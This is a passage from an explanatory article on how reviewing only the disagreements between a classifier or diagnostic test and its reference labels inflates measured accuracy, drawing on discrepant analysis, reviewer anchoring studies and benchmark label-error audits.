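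Discrepant analysis was meant to remove this penalty. Hadgu, Miller and McAdam criticised it for biasing results towards the new test, while Green, Black and Johnson argued that this bias can be small. Hawkins and colleagues describe the dispute as partly about whether the upward bias roughly cancels the downward bias from the older test's errors, which would make discrepant analysis the better of two flawed methods.

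An example with plausible figures shows why both sides had reasonable arguments. Suppose 500 of 10,000 women are infected, a prevalence of 5%. Culture misses 30% of infections but never gives a false positive. The new test finds 90% of infections and correctly clears 99% of uninfected women, a share called its *specificity*. The two tests err independently.

The test's specificity appears to be only 97.6% when scored against culture, because 135 infections that culture missed count as false alarms. A perfect third test identifies these infections, which raises the specificity to the correct 99.0%. But the sensitivity, which was correct at 90%, rises to 92.8%, because the 15 infections that both tests missed are never counted as infections. The review removes a 1.4-point error from the specificity and adds a 2.8-point error to the sensitivity. Someone mainly worried about false alarms could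 reasonably accept this trade.

The trade-off gets worse if the third test shares the new test's weaknesses. Suppose both detect DNA and react to the same contamination, so the third test confirms half of the new test's false positives. In the formula for classifiers, this corresponds to a high α for wrong positive predictions. The next table shows the result at three prevalences. *Positive predictive value* is the share of positive results that are correct.

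| Prevalence | Sensitivity: true | Sensitivity: after review | Positive predictive value: true | Positive predictive value: after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.0% | 95.2% | 47.6% | 73.8% |
| 5% | 90.0% | 93.4% | 82.6% | 91.3% |
| 20% | 90.0% | 92.9% | 95.7% | 97.9% |

When infection is rare, false positives make up a large share of all positive results, so wrongly confirming half of them makes the test's positive results look much more reliable than they are. At a prevalence of 1%, most positive results are wrong, but the revised figures suggest that about three in four are correct. Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, likewise found that a low proportion of abnormal specimens particularly affects the estimates of sensitivity and positive predictive value. They also found that the bias usually favours the new test.

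Hawkins and colleagues show that discrepant analysis always raises the accuracy figures but doesn't always move them further from the truth. Errors in the older test can make the original figures too high or too low, or can cancel out. Discrepant analysis corrects only the errors that show up as disagreements, so without information about the cases where the tests agree, nobody can tell whether the new figures are closer to the truth.

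### One study before and after

Patel, Sachdev and colleagues (2010) give the raw counts from a real evaluation in *Prevalence of Chlamydia infection among women visiting a gynaecology outpatient department*. They had developed a cheap DNA test for chlamydia and tried it on swabs from women with symptoms at a hospital in Delhi. About 23% of the women turned out to have the infection. For 274 swabs, the researchers compared the test with an older method in which a technician stains the bacteria with a fluorescent antibody and counts them under a microscope.

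The two methods agreed on 246 swabs, 59 positive and 187 negative. Of the 28 swabs on which they disagreed, 24 were positive only on the DNA test and 4 only under the microscope. The team examined these 28 with a third method, fluorescent probes that bind to the bacterium's genetic material. The result matched the DNA test in 11 cases and the microscope in the other 17.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
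| Agreement | 89.8% | 93.8% |
| Sensitivity | 93.6% | 94.5% |
| Specificity | 88.6% | 93.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 71.0% | 84.3% |

The third method agreed with the older one in most of the disputed cases, but the DNA test's figures still went up. The 11 results that agreed with the DNA test raised its score, and the 17 that disagreed did not lower it, because the team had already counted those cases as errors.

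Some of the rise is surely deserved, because the microscope method misses infections. The team counted a swab as positive only if more than ten bacteria were visible, and it cites an estimate that about 30% of clinical samples contain ten or fewer. But a DNA test may also miss infections with so few bacteria, in which case some of the 187 double negatives were infected, and the team retested none of them. Hospital records of how patients responded to treatment supported the new classifications, but the team cites these records only for the disputed cases.

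Patel and colleagues also compared their test with a commercial DNA test on another 319 swabs. They settled disagreements by looking for two other chlamydia genes, and counted a swab as positive if at least two DNA methods, including their own test, were positive. Agreement rose from 95.3% to 98.1%, and the positive predictive value from 82.1% to 94.5%. When their test was positive and the commercial test was negative, only one more positive result was needed to count their test as correct.

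Most specialists in test evaluation now agree with the critics of discrepant analysis. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 209 articles on evaluating a test without a perfect standard and concluded that discrepant analysis is typically not recommended because it gives biased estimates. *Evaluation of the performance of nucleic acid amplification tests (NAATs)*, a review of chlamydia and gonorrhoea testing, gives discrepant analysis as a reason published studies of vaginal swabs may overestimate accuracy.

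Some studies still revise their scores after reviewing only the disagreements. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports that, after 62 discrepant results were investigated, agreement on positive samples rose to 95.3%, while agreement on negative samples stayed at 99.9%. Other studies investigate their discrepancies but leave the main figures unchanged, as in *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* and *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*.

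### From laboratory tests to classifiers

For a finished model, the analogy with a laboratory test is nearly exact, and in some evaluations the model is itself a laboratory test. *Automated Scoring of Chromogenic Media for Detection of Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus aureus* describes software that decides from photographs of culture plates whether a drug-resistant bacterium has grown. The researchers compared the software's answers with those of laboratory technologists, and a supervisor or laboratory director reviewed only the images on which they disagreed. On some of these plates, the software had found a colony that the technologist missed. Plates on which both missed a colony would not have been reviewed. If the researchers had changed the technologists' readings and recalculated the software's accuracy, the formula for *R* would have applied unchanged.

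The analogy with a laboratory test no longer holds when the team retrains, because the test's chemistry is fixed but the next version of the classifier learns from the revised training labels. If the reviewer accepts some of the model's wrong predictions on training items, the next model will learn those mistakes and tend to repeat them on test items, where the reviewer may have accepted the same mistakes.

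The revised test labels also lower the score of a model that stops making these mistakes. After one review with an α of 0.2, about 40 of the 1,000 test labels are wrong, and all of them match the old model's predictions. Suppose the team retrains and the new model corrects these 40 errors and changes nothing else. Its true accuracy rises from 85.0% to 89.0%, but its measured accuracy falls from 89.0% to 85.0%. A team that looks only at the score would discard the better model. The reviewer could correct the 40 labels in the next cycle, since they are now disagreements, but only if the team keeps the new model long enough to review it.

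Retraining does not always add to the inflation. If the new model makes different mistakes, fewer of them will match the wrong labels from the last review. Suppose the retrained model is again 85% accurate but repeats only half of the old mistakes, including half of those that match wrong labels. A second review with an α of 0.2 then brings the score to 89.6%, compared with 91.2% for an unchanged model. The risk of inflation is greatest when the mistakes are systematic, because a model is most likely to learn and keep those.

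A reviewer's errors can also raise the score much more for a classifier than for a diagnostic test. In the example with 220 patients, the new test was wrong and the comparison test right for only one patient, so even an α of 1 would have added less than half a percentage point. Nearly all the inflation came from the agreed errors. In the 1,000-item test set, the classifier is wrong and the label right for 138 items, so each increase of 0.1 in α adds about 1.4 points to the score. The new test's answer also doesn't influence the third test in a laboratory, but a human reviewer can often see the model's prediction.

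## How far do reviewers follow the prediction they are shown?

The earlier calculations used a wrong-acceptance rate, α, of 0.2 as an illustration. Experiments on people who check a computer's answers suggest that the real rate can be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. It depends mostly on how easily the reviewer can tell that an answer is wrong.

### Why reviewers accept wrong predictions

α would be above zero even if reviewers saw no prediction, because some cases are hard. A pathologist may independently make the same mistake as the model, such as labelling a small, dark tumour nucleus as a lymphocyte.

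Reviewers usually agree with a prediction more often when they can see it. *Anchoring* is the tendency of people's judgements to shift towards an answer they have been shown. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1974 that even an uninformative number can shift people's estimates. When the suggestion comes from a machine, researchers also use the term *automation bias*, the tendency to accept automated advice and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research.

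A reviewer who can't decide between two classes and knows that the model is right 85% of the time can reasonably choose the model's answer. But a label chosen this way is no use for testing the model, because it will match the prediction whether or not the prediction is right.

### Two parsers and three sets of labels

In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) measured how this affects a score. The task was grammatical analysis, in which an annotator labels each word in a sentence with its part of speech, the word it depends on (its *head*) and the type of relation between the two. In "she needs help", the head of "help" is "needs". Programs called parsers do this automatically, and many of the datasets used to test them consist of parser output that people have corrected.

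The team took 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. The five annotators were students who had trained for two months and then spent five months annotating sentences from the same collection. For each sentence, the team gave them different jobs at random:

- One annotated the sentence from scratch, and another corrected that annotation.
- A third corrected the output of a parser called Turbo.
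- A fourth corrected the output of another parser, RBG.
- The fifth acted as judge and ranked the three corrected versions wherever they differed.

Neither the reviewers nor the judges knew which versions came from a program. The team also put a mark beside every word. Reviewers had to either delete the mark to approve the word or add a correction after it, so they could not accept a word by overlooking it.

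This produced three sets of reference labels for the same sentences. The table gives the share of words for which each parser found the right head, according to each set.

| Labels made by correcting | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| A person's annotation | 87.3% | 87.2% |
| Turbo's output | 91.9% | 89.2% |
| RBG's output | 88.7% | 91.2% |

The two parsers scored equally well on the human-based labels. Each scored at least four points higher on labels made from its own output, so about a third of its errors seemed to disappear. Comparing the two on the Turbo-based labels would have wrongly put Turbo 2.7 points ahead.

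Turbo also gained 1.4 points on labels made from RBG's output, and RBG gained 2.0 on labels made from Turbo's. The parsers gave the same head to 91% of the words, so they shared some mistakes, and a reviewer who missed a shared mistake raised both scores. A team therefore can't rule out inflation by taking suggestions from one model and testing another.

Part of the gain was deserved. The judges preferred the human-based head in 64% of the 444 cases where the human-based and Turbo-based labels differed, and the head from the corrected parser output in the other 36%. For RBG, they preferred the human-based head in 61% of 435 cases. They preferred it in 78% to 79% of cases when a reviewer had approved a head that only one parser gave, but in only 58% when both parsers gave it. Two parsers that agree are often right, so some of the gain on the other parser's labels probably came from mistakes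 in the human annotation.

These numbers give a rough estimate of α. Turbo's heads differed from the human-based labels on 12.7% of words, but reviewers changed the head on only 8.1% of words, so they must have left the disputed head in place on at least 4.6%. If 64% of the disputed heads they left were wrong, as the judges' preferences suggest, the reviewers accepted about 26% of Turbo's wrong heads. The same calculation for RBG gives 22%. The reviewers were trained and had to approve every word explicitly.

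### Why agreement between reviewers proves little

Many teams have two people review each item and treat their agreement as evidence that the labels are right, which works only if the two make their mistakes independently. Suppose two reviewers see the same 100 wrong predictions in a two-class task, and both find the same 40 plausible. They accept those 40 and correct the other 60, so they agree on all 100 items even though 40 of the labels are wrong.

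Berzak and colleagues cite a 1993 experiment from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of analysed sentences. Annotators agreed on 92.8% of part-of-speech tags when they worked from scratch and on 96.5% when they corrected a program's output. The higher agreement could mean either that the program's suggestions prevented careless slips or that they led both annotators into the same mistakes. The Penn Treebank team also judged the corrected tags more accurate. In contrast, Berzak and colleagues found that from-scratch annotations were more accurate once a second person had also reviewed them.

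### Checking an AI's reading of a table

To measure α directly, researchers need predictions that they know to be wrong. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, planted such errors in an experiment with 2,784 crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions beside it, and had to decide whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves but presented them as extracted by an AI.

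The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong, depending on the participant's group. Everyone then saw the same seven tables in random order, four of them with a wrong figure. The researchers measured performance on these seven tables. They also randomised two other conditions.

- **Correction effort.** Half the participants had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures, so they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct values. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the rest, and a regression that controlled for personal characteristics found no difference in accuracy.
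- **Bonus pay.** Half were offered an extra £0.75 if they finished among the most accurate tenth. This had no meaningful effect.

The quality of the first three suggestions made no meaningful difference either. Participants who had just seen three errors were not noticeably more careful.

Attitudes to AI mattered more. About 1,200 participants had answered a survey on the subject a week earlier. Those with a more favourable view accepted more of the wrong figures and were less accurate, even after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Attitudes were not randomly assigned, so some other trait may explain the difference. Still, Beck and colleagues suggest that AI researchers may be lenient when they evaluate automated systems. In a review cycle, the reviewer often works closely with the people who built the model.

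The type of error made the largest difference. Participants caught 82% of the figures with a simple slip, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. These rates correspond to α values of 0.18, 0.23 and 0.69.

Anchoring can't account for all of the highest figure. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so some participants might have made the same mistakes unaided. In one table, the suggested value was correct, but participants had to know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity to recognise this. Only 21% handled that table correctly, so most rejected a correct suggestion. They seem to have lacked the knowledge to judge it, which is a different problem from trusting the AI too much, although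 the cause of a mistake makes no difference to a model's score.

### Labels suggested by language models

Many teams now ask a large language model to suggest labels and have people check them. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this with 410 crowdworkers in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*. In the main experiment, participants marked which of 20 themes appeared in each of 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccines. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

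Some groups worked unaided. Others saw themes suggested by GPT-4, shown as plain text, as text labelled as AI-generated, or as options already highlighted on the screen. Another group saw text suggestions from Llama 3.1, an openly available model.

The unaided majorities chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 suggested for the excerpts. When people could see the suggestions, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on the format. The share of suggested themes that all five people chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%, and a team could easily mistake this increased agreement for better labels. The suggestions also changed how often themes seemed to come up. The unaided majorities found the theme "basing decisions on data" in 4 excerpts, while people who saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text found it in 19.

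The researchers then scored the same model answers against both sets of labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and extra labels. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against those made with its help. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. For a theme about trust in community organisations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82.

Participants took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 seconds without help, although part of the difference may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

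The unaided majorities left out 60% of the themes that GPT-4 suggested, while the assisted majorities left out only 13% to 19%. The suggestions therefore changed the result for at least 68% to 78% of the themes that would otherwise have been left out. If the unaided majorities were always right, α would be very high. That assumption probably overstates the error, because people who label unaided overlook things. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on what short texts reveal about their speakers, an expert rechecked texts on which people and models disagreed. The original annotators had usually been right when they assigned a label, but for many labels they had missed about half the cases. Annotators saw the model's output only after their first judgement, to avoid anchoring.

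Many of the themes in the New York conversations are also open to interpretation, so nobody can say exactly how many of the accepted suggestions were wrong. The experiment is better evidence about scores than about α. It shows that a model's score can rise by 0.3 when people see its suggestions while labelling, even if five people consider every item.

Other language models would probably also score higher against such labels. GPT-4's labels matched Llama's with an F1 of 0.62, higher than either model's F1 against the majority labels of unaided annotators. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) also reports that language models' labels agree more with each other than with those of human annotators. This resembles the overlap between Berzak's two parsers, but neither language-model study tested one model on labels made with another's help.

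A high acceptance rate can also mean that the suggestions are good. *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth* (Ding, Botzer and Weninger, 2022) describes an experiment in which crowdworkers checked links between names in a text and Wikipedia articles. Some links came from the original human labels and others from two models, and workers could keep, change or remove each one. They kept the models' links about as often as the human ones, or more often. The models' precision (the share of their links counted as correct) was far higher when scored by the workers' decisions than when scored against the original labels.

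Ding and colleagues conclude that the usual scoring is too strict, and they are probably partly right, since a name can have more than one acceptable link. Lenient workers could also explain some of the rise. Workers had to pass a short control task, but the study has no estimate of how often they kept a wrong link.

### Does expertise protect a reviewer?

Crowdworkers may be easier to sway than the specialists who review labels in many projects. Medical imaging experiments give some idea of the difference, but their results vary widely.

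*Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale. Each image came with a suggested rating, which was correct for the first ten images, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every experience level rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 20% correctly, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%. The implied α is at most 0.80, 0.75 and 0.55 respectively, and could be somewhat lower because some of the wrong ratings may have differed from the suggested one.

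Training gave much better protection in an experiment by Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. Twenty trainee radiologists read written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Junior trainees recommended the correct next step in 77% of cases when the estimate was right and 45% when it was wrong. For advanced trainees, who had completed a period of work in breast imaging, the figures were 91% and 89%. By the same reasoning as before, α was at most 0.55 for the junior trainees and 0.11 for the advanced ones.

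These two results for experienced readers, 0.55 and 0.11, are far apart, probably in part because the wrong risk estimates were easy to spot. They differed from the correct ones by 33 to 80 percentage points, and the advanced trainees' median confidence in them was 1 on a scale of 1 to 5. The mammogram readers had also just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. Both experiments were small, and neither used a real diagnostic product.

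Neither experiment had a condition without AI advice, so they can't fully separate anchoring from ordinary error. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain, both with and without marks from an AI. Of the scans on which the AI had marked something that was not an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called 63% clean without the marks and 23% with them. Very experienced readers called 63% clean either way. Anchoring therefore accounted for a 40-percentage-point change among the inexperienced readers and none among the very experienced, but with only 30 readings per group in each condition, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

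Warning reviewers not to trust the system may not help much either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites an experiment in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after the researchers told them it was unreliable.

### Studies that found little or no anchoring

In *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (2023), Mikulová, Straka and colleagues repeated the comparison between correcting a parser's output and working from scratch, using Czech newspaper text. Four annotators used both methods, on different passages. Without other aids, they gave the right head to 96.5% of words with either method. Working from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long, and annotators agreed with each other more when they started from the parser's output. The team concluded that the parser saved time without reducing quality.

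Their parser found the right head for about 93% of words in similar text, compared with 87% for the parsers in Berzak's experiment, so it gave annotators fewer mistakes to miss. The corrected annotations were as accurate as those made from scratch, but that doesn't mean annotators rejected the parser's mistakes. The parser was wrong on about 7% of heads or more, and the corrected annotations were wrong on 3.5%. Annotators could have accepted up to half of the parser's wrong heads and still reached that accuracy, provided that the suggestions saved them from mistakes of their own.

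How much a score is inflated depends on which mistakes remain as well as how many. A parser mistake that a reviewer leaves in place raises the parser's score, while a careless slip by someone annotating from scratch usually lowers it. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work which found that errors are more systematic after pre-annotation and more random when people annotate without it. Two equally accurate sets of labels can therefore give the same model very different scores.

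The reference labels in the Czech experiment were not fully independent, either. The people who wrote the guidelines made these labels by comparing all four annotations of each passage, two of which started from the parser's output, and settling the differences. A parser mistake that all four annotators made would have stayed in the reference labels.

*Digital Registrar* (Chow, Chang and colleagues, 2026) also reports no systematic anchoring. Two pathologists extracted facts such as tumour type and stage from 893 written reports by editing a language model's draft, then labelled 196 of the reports again without the draft. Kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, differed between the two rounds by only 0.015 on average and was the same in 72 of 93 comparisons. This is reassuring about consistency, but kappa doesn't measure how often the pathologists kept a wrong entry in the draft.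 They may also have remembered some of their answers from the first round.

The task itself probably helped. The answer is usually written somewhere in the report, so a pathologist can check an entry by finding the right sentence, which isn't possible when interpreting a conversation or rating a mammogram. Names and other personal details in medical records can also be checked against the text, and *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification* found that suggestions for finding them saved time and made little difference to quality.

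### A plausible range for α

The table collects the estimates. "Up to" marks an upper limit, where some of the reviewers' mistakes may not have matched the suggestion.

| Experiment | Reviewers and task | α |
|---|---|---|
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Advanced trainees, obviously wrong risk estimates | Up to 0.11 |
| Beck and colleagues | Crowdworkers, slips and misplaced figures | 0.18–0.23 |
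| Berzak and colleagues | Trained students, a parser's wrong heads | 0.22–0.26 |
| Mikulová and colleagues | Annotators, a better parser's wrong heads | Up to 0.5 |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Junior trainees, obviously wrong risk estimates | Up to 0.55 |
| Beck and colleagues | Crowdworkers, errors about reporting rules | 0.69 |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Radiologists, wrong mammogram ratings | Up to 0.55–0.80 |

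An α between 0.1 and 0.3 seems reasonable for trained reviewers and mistakes that a careful look will reveal. For borderline cases, or reviewers who don't know the rules well, α could be 0.5 or more. A typical review includes both kinds of case, so someone who knows nothing else about a project might assume a value between 0.1 and 0.5. In the earlier test set of 1,000 items, where the model's true accuracy is 85.0%, this range gives a measured accuracy of 87.6% to 93.1% after one review.

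This range is a judgement, and the true value for a given project could fall outside it. None of these experiments reproduced a review cycle, in which the label already on file is usually correct when the prediction is wrong. A reviewer who can see both only has to choose between them, which should be easier than finding the answer alone. The existing label can also bias the reviewer towards keeping it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) found that showing a language model reviewer an earlier wrong label prevented 48% of corrections. If people react similarly, they will accept fewer wrong predictions but also reject more correct ones.

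Other differences raise α. Disagreements between a model and its labels tend to involve the hardest cases, whereas researchers who plant errors often choose cases with a clear answer. Reviewers may also make the same mistakes as the model, especially if they helped to label its training data. Blind labelling would remove anchoring, but not these shared mistakes.

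## When does correcting test labels make a score more accurate?

Leaving wrong labels in a test set also distorts the reported accuracy, usually by making it too low. Relabelling can therefore bring the score closer to the true accuracy even if the review inflates it somewhat. Whether it does depends mainly on how many of the labellers' mistakes the model shares and how often the reviewer accepts a wrong prediction.

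### How much wrong labels cost a good model

Suppose a share η of the labels in a two-class test set is wrong, and the labels and the model err independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the measured accuracy before any review is:

*R* = *a*(1 − η) + (1 − *a*)η

With a true accuracy of 85% and 8% of the labels wrong, this gives 78.2% + 1.2% = 79.4%, the starting score on the 1,000-item test set. That is 5.6 points below the true accuracy, a gap equal to η(2*a* − 1), which is larger for better models. With the same labels, the gap is 1.6 points for a model that is right 60% of the time and 8 points for a perfect model, which scores 92%.

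Wrong labels also shrink the measured difference between any two models. The true difference is multiplied by 1 − 2η, here 0.84, so a 5-point lead looks like 4.2 points. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that the better of two models still scores higher if every label is equally likely to be wrong and, with two classes, fewer than half are wrong. This is not guaranteed for any other pattern of mistakes. Real labelling mistakes tend to cluster on confusing items, so they can change the models' ranking as well as their scores.

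### How much of a rise is real?

In the running example, one review with an α of 0.2 raised the score from 79.4% to 89.0%. The true accuracy is 85.0%, so 5.6 points of the rise are real correction and the other 4.0 are inflation. The inflation comes from 28 wrong predictions that the reviewer accepted and 12 agreed errors. Those 12 also counted as correct before the review, but they were partly offsetting 68 right answers that had been marked wrong. The review marked those 68 as correct, so nothing offsets the 12 anymore.

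A real team doesn't know the true accuracy. In every project in this table, it would see only that the model and the labels disagreed on 206 items, that the reviewer changed 96 labels to match the model, and that the score rose from 79.4% to 89.0%.

| Wrong labels corrected | Right labels spoiled | Agreed errors | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0 | 0 | 89.0% |
| 68 | 28 | 12 | 85.0% |
| 0 | 96 | 0 | 79.4% |

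The whole rise is real in the first project and inflation in the last. The last project requires an α of 0.47, which is within the range that the experiments on reviewers suggest. If more of the agreed items had wrong labels, the true accuracy would be even lower. To tell these projects apart, the team would have to find out how many of the 96 changes were right and how many agreed items have a wrong label.

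In the running example, the revised score of 89.0% is still a better estimate than the original 79.4%, because it is closer to 85.0%. If α is above about 0.32, the original score is closer.

Even if the reviewer makes no mistakes, reviewing only the disagreements can make the score less accurate, because it doesn't correct the label errors that the model shares. Suppose the model shares 30 of the 80 label errors. The original score is then 2 points too low, but the revised score is 3 points too high. In a two-class task, this kind of review brings the score closer to the truth only if the model shares less than a third of the label errors.

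### Errors in well-known test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. The estimates ranged from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for a set of doodles.

A model flagged items whose labels looked improbable. Five crowdworkers then judged each flagged item or, for the two largest collections, each item in a random sample of those flagged. They saw the existing label and the model's preferred label in random order, without being told which was which, and could also answer "both" or "neither". The team counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five thought it fitted. About half of the flagged labels failed this check.

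The 3.3% is a minimum because the crowdworkers saw only flagged items. Experts later reviewed 1,934 ImageNet images and found label problems in 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones. Since 89% of ImageNet's images were unflagged, most of the label problems were in unflagged images. This raised the estimate for ImageNet from 6% to nearly 20%, although more than half of the problems in unflagged images were photographs that fit both suggested classes.

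On the same flagged images, the experts also replaced the label with the model's suggestion less often than the crowdworkers did (17.7% of cases, against 24.7%). The experts would therefore have rejected at least 28% of the crowdworkers' corrections. The crowdworkers spent about 5 seconds on each image and the experts spent 67. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that the experts could more often think of a better class than the two on offer.

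Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet models on the whole test set, but it drastically changed their ranking on the 1,428 images with a corrected label. On these images, NASNet-large ranked first with the original labels and 29th with the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more of the labellers' systematic mistakes.

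How the team chose these images may partly explain the reversal. A ResNet-50 had proposed every corrected label, which favours models that resemble it. Two versions of ResNet-50 from different software libraries ranked second and 28th among the 34 models, so network size can't be the whole explanation.

### When the original score is too high

Wrong test labels can raise a model's score if the model has learned the labellers' mistakes. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, found this in a collection of 400,000 scanned pages that researchers use to test programs that sort documents into 16 types, such as letters and invoices. Over about two years, seven undergraduate volunteers checked every page against written criteria for its existing category. They saw the existing label, but the procedure did not use a model's predictions. The project lead then reviewed every page the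 volunteers had rejected or were unsure about, and a sample of those they had accepted.

About 10.5% of the labels were faulty, including labels on pages that fit several categories or none. Yet the best published model has a reported accuracy of 98.8%, which it could reach only by reproducing most of the wrong labels. The training and test labels came from the same archive and had the same kinds of mistakes.

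Larson and Leach trained LayoutLMv3 on the original labels. On the 1,166 test pages that they moved to a new category, the model predicted the old category 76% of the time and the new one 16%. We can use their figures to calculate the model's score on the 36,446 test pages with a settled label, under three versions of those labels.

| Test labels | LayoutLMv3's score |
|---|---|
| Original | 96.5% |
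| Corrected only where model and label disagree | 97.0% |
| All corrected | 94.6% |

The original labels overstate the model's accuracy by 1.9 points. Reviewing only the pages where the model disagrees with the label would increase the overstatement to 2.4 points, even if the reviewer made no mistakes, because it would miss the 884 pages where the model repeated the wrong label.

The same audit had the opposite effect on ten classifiers that had never trained on this collection. Their scores rose by 2.9 to 6.4 points on the corrected test set, partly because it leaves out pages without a clear answer. These classifiers had not learned the archive's labelling mistakes, so those mistakes had mostly lowered their scores on the original test set.

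Guo found a similar effect in ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark made of images that an earlier model had failed to classify. About half of the images come from ImageNet, so he could rescore that half with the new labels from Volkov and colleagues. When he accepted both the new and the old labels, the best model's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. He also scored the images that contain at least one ImageNet class, accepting only classes that the annotators had found in the image, and there accuracy rose from 64.3% to just 65.3%. The model gained credit for 26% of its original errors but lost it for 13% of its original successes, where it had predicted a class that wasn't in the image. Keeping the old labels has the same flaw as disagreement-only review, because it can never lower the model's score.

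The seven annotators in Volkov and colleagues' study were not experts in the subjects of the photographs, and they saw model suggestions as they worked. But they labelled every image from scratch, so they could find errors that a model shared with the original labels. Accuracy rose with the new labels by up to 1.2% for models trained on ImageNet's labels and by 5% to 6% for general-purpose models that take both images and text. This again fits the idea that models trained on a dataset learn its mistakes. However, annotators who later rechecked the images saw suggestions from general-purpose models, and these suggestions may have moved some labels towards those models' answers.

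### Eye scans that specialists read again

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models*, tested a finished classifier on 736,083 retinal photographs from a nationwide screening programme. The classifier detects whether diabetes has damaged the eye enough for the patient to need a referral. Its output differed from the certified graders' labels on 67,225 images.

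Two ophthalmologists read a random sample of these disagreements again, and a senior colleague decided the cases where they differed. They saw neither the program's answer nor the original label.

- Of 880 images that only the graders had called positive, the ophthalmologists judged 560 (64%) to be negative.
- Of 2,710 images that only the program had called positive, they judged 140 (5%) to be positive.

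The team applied these error rates to all the disagreements, which raised the program's estimated sensitivity from 79.6% to 92.1% and its specificity from 91.6% to 92.1%. The team had to change only about 1.2% of the labels. Sensitivity rose so much because only 6% of the images had a positive label, and almost 6,000 of the 9,339 cases that the program seemed to have missed were probably healthy eyes or mild cases that needed no referral.

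Correcting labels can raise one measure and lower another. *RePOPE* (2025) relabelled a benchmark that asks whether an object appears in a picture. Under the new labels, models' recall (the share of objects present that they found) rose, but their precision (the share of their "yes" answers that were right) fell.

Much of the improvement in the eye study is probably real. The ophthalmologists were not shown an answer that could anchor their judgement, and the program stayed the same throughout. But nobody reread the 632,457 images that both the program and the graders had called negative. If 0.5% of those images showed damage that needed a referral, the program missed about 3,200 more cases and its sensitivity is 85.7%. At 1%, its sensitivity is 80.2%, almost back to the original figure.

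Wang and colleagues point out that the corrected sensitivity nearly matches the 92.5% that an earlier version of the program achieved in laboratory tests. This is weak evidence that the correction is right, because reviewing only the cases where the program and the labels disagree can raise measured sensitivity but not lower it, whatever the true value. The corrected specificity was still 6.4 points below the laboratory figure.

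### Identical images with opposite labels

Comparing files can reveal some label errors without a reviewer or a model. In *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, Hua and Zhou (2026) compared the files in a public archive of 1,224 microscope images of mouth tissue and found 14 pairs of identical files with one copy labelled cancer and the other normal. Any classifier that gives the same answer for both copies is marked wrong on exactly one of them.

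Hua and Zhou removed all 28 images because they couldn't tell which labels were right. They also deleted two redundant copies and kept near-duplicates on the same side of each split. AUROC rose from 89.4% to 90.9% for a standard model and from 90.6% to 92.1% for their proposed method, although removing duplicates normally lowers a score. AUROC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen cancer image higher than a randomly chosen normal one.

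The team concludes that wrong labels had lowered the scores by more than the near-duplicates had raised them. This is plausible, and the choice of images to remove can't have favoured either model, because it didn't depend on any classifier's predictions. But the 1.5-point rises are smaller than the variation between runs, and *balanced accuracy*, the average of sensitivity and specificity, barely changed for the standard model and fell slightly for the other. The team also retrained both models on the cleaned data, so the rises can't be attributed to the test labels alone.

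Even an accurate score on this archive would have poorly predicted performance at other hospitals. On images from 150 patients treated elsewhere, AUROC fell to 58.0% for the standard model and 50.2% for the proposed one (50% is chance level).
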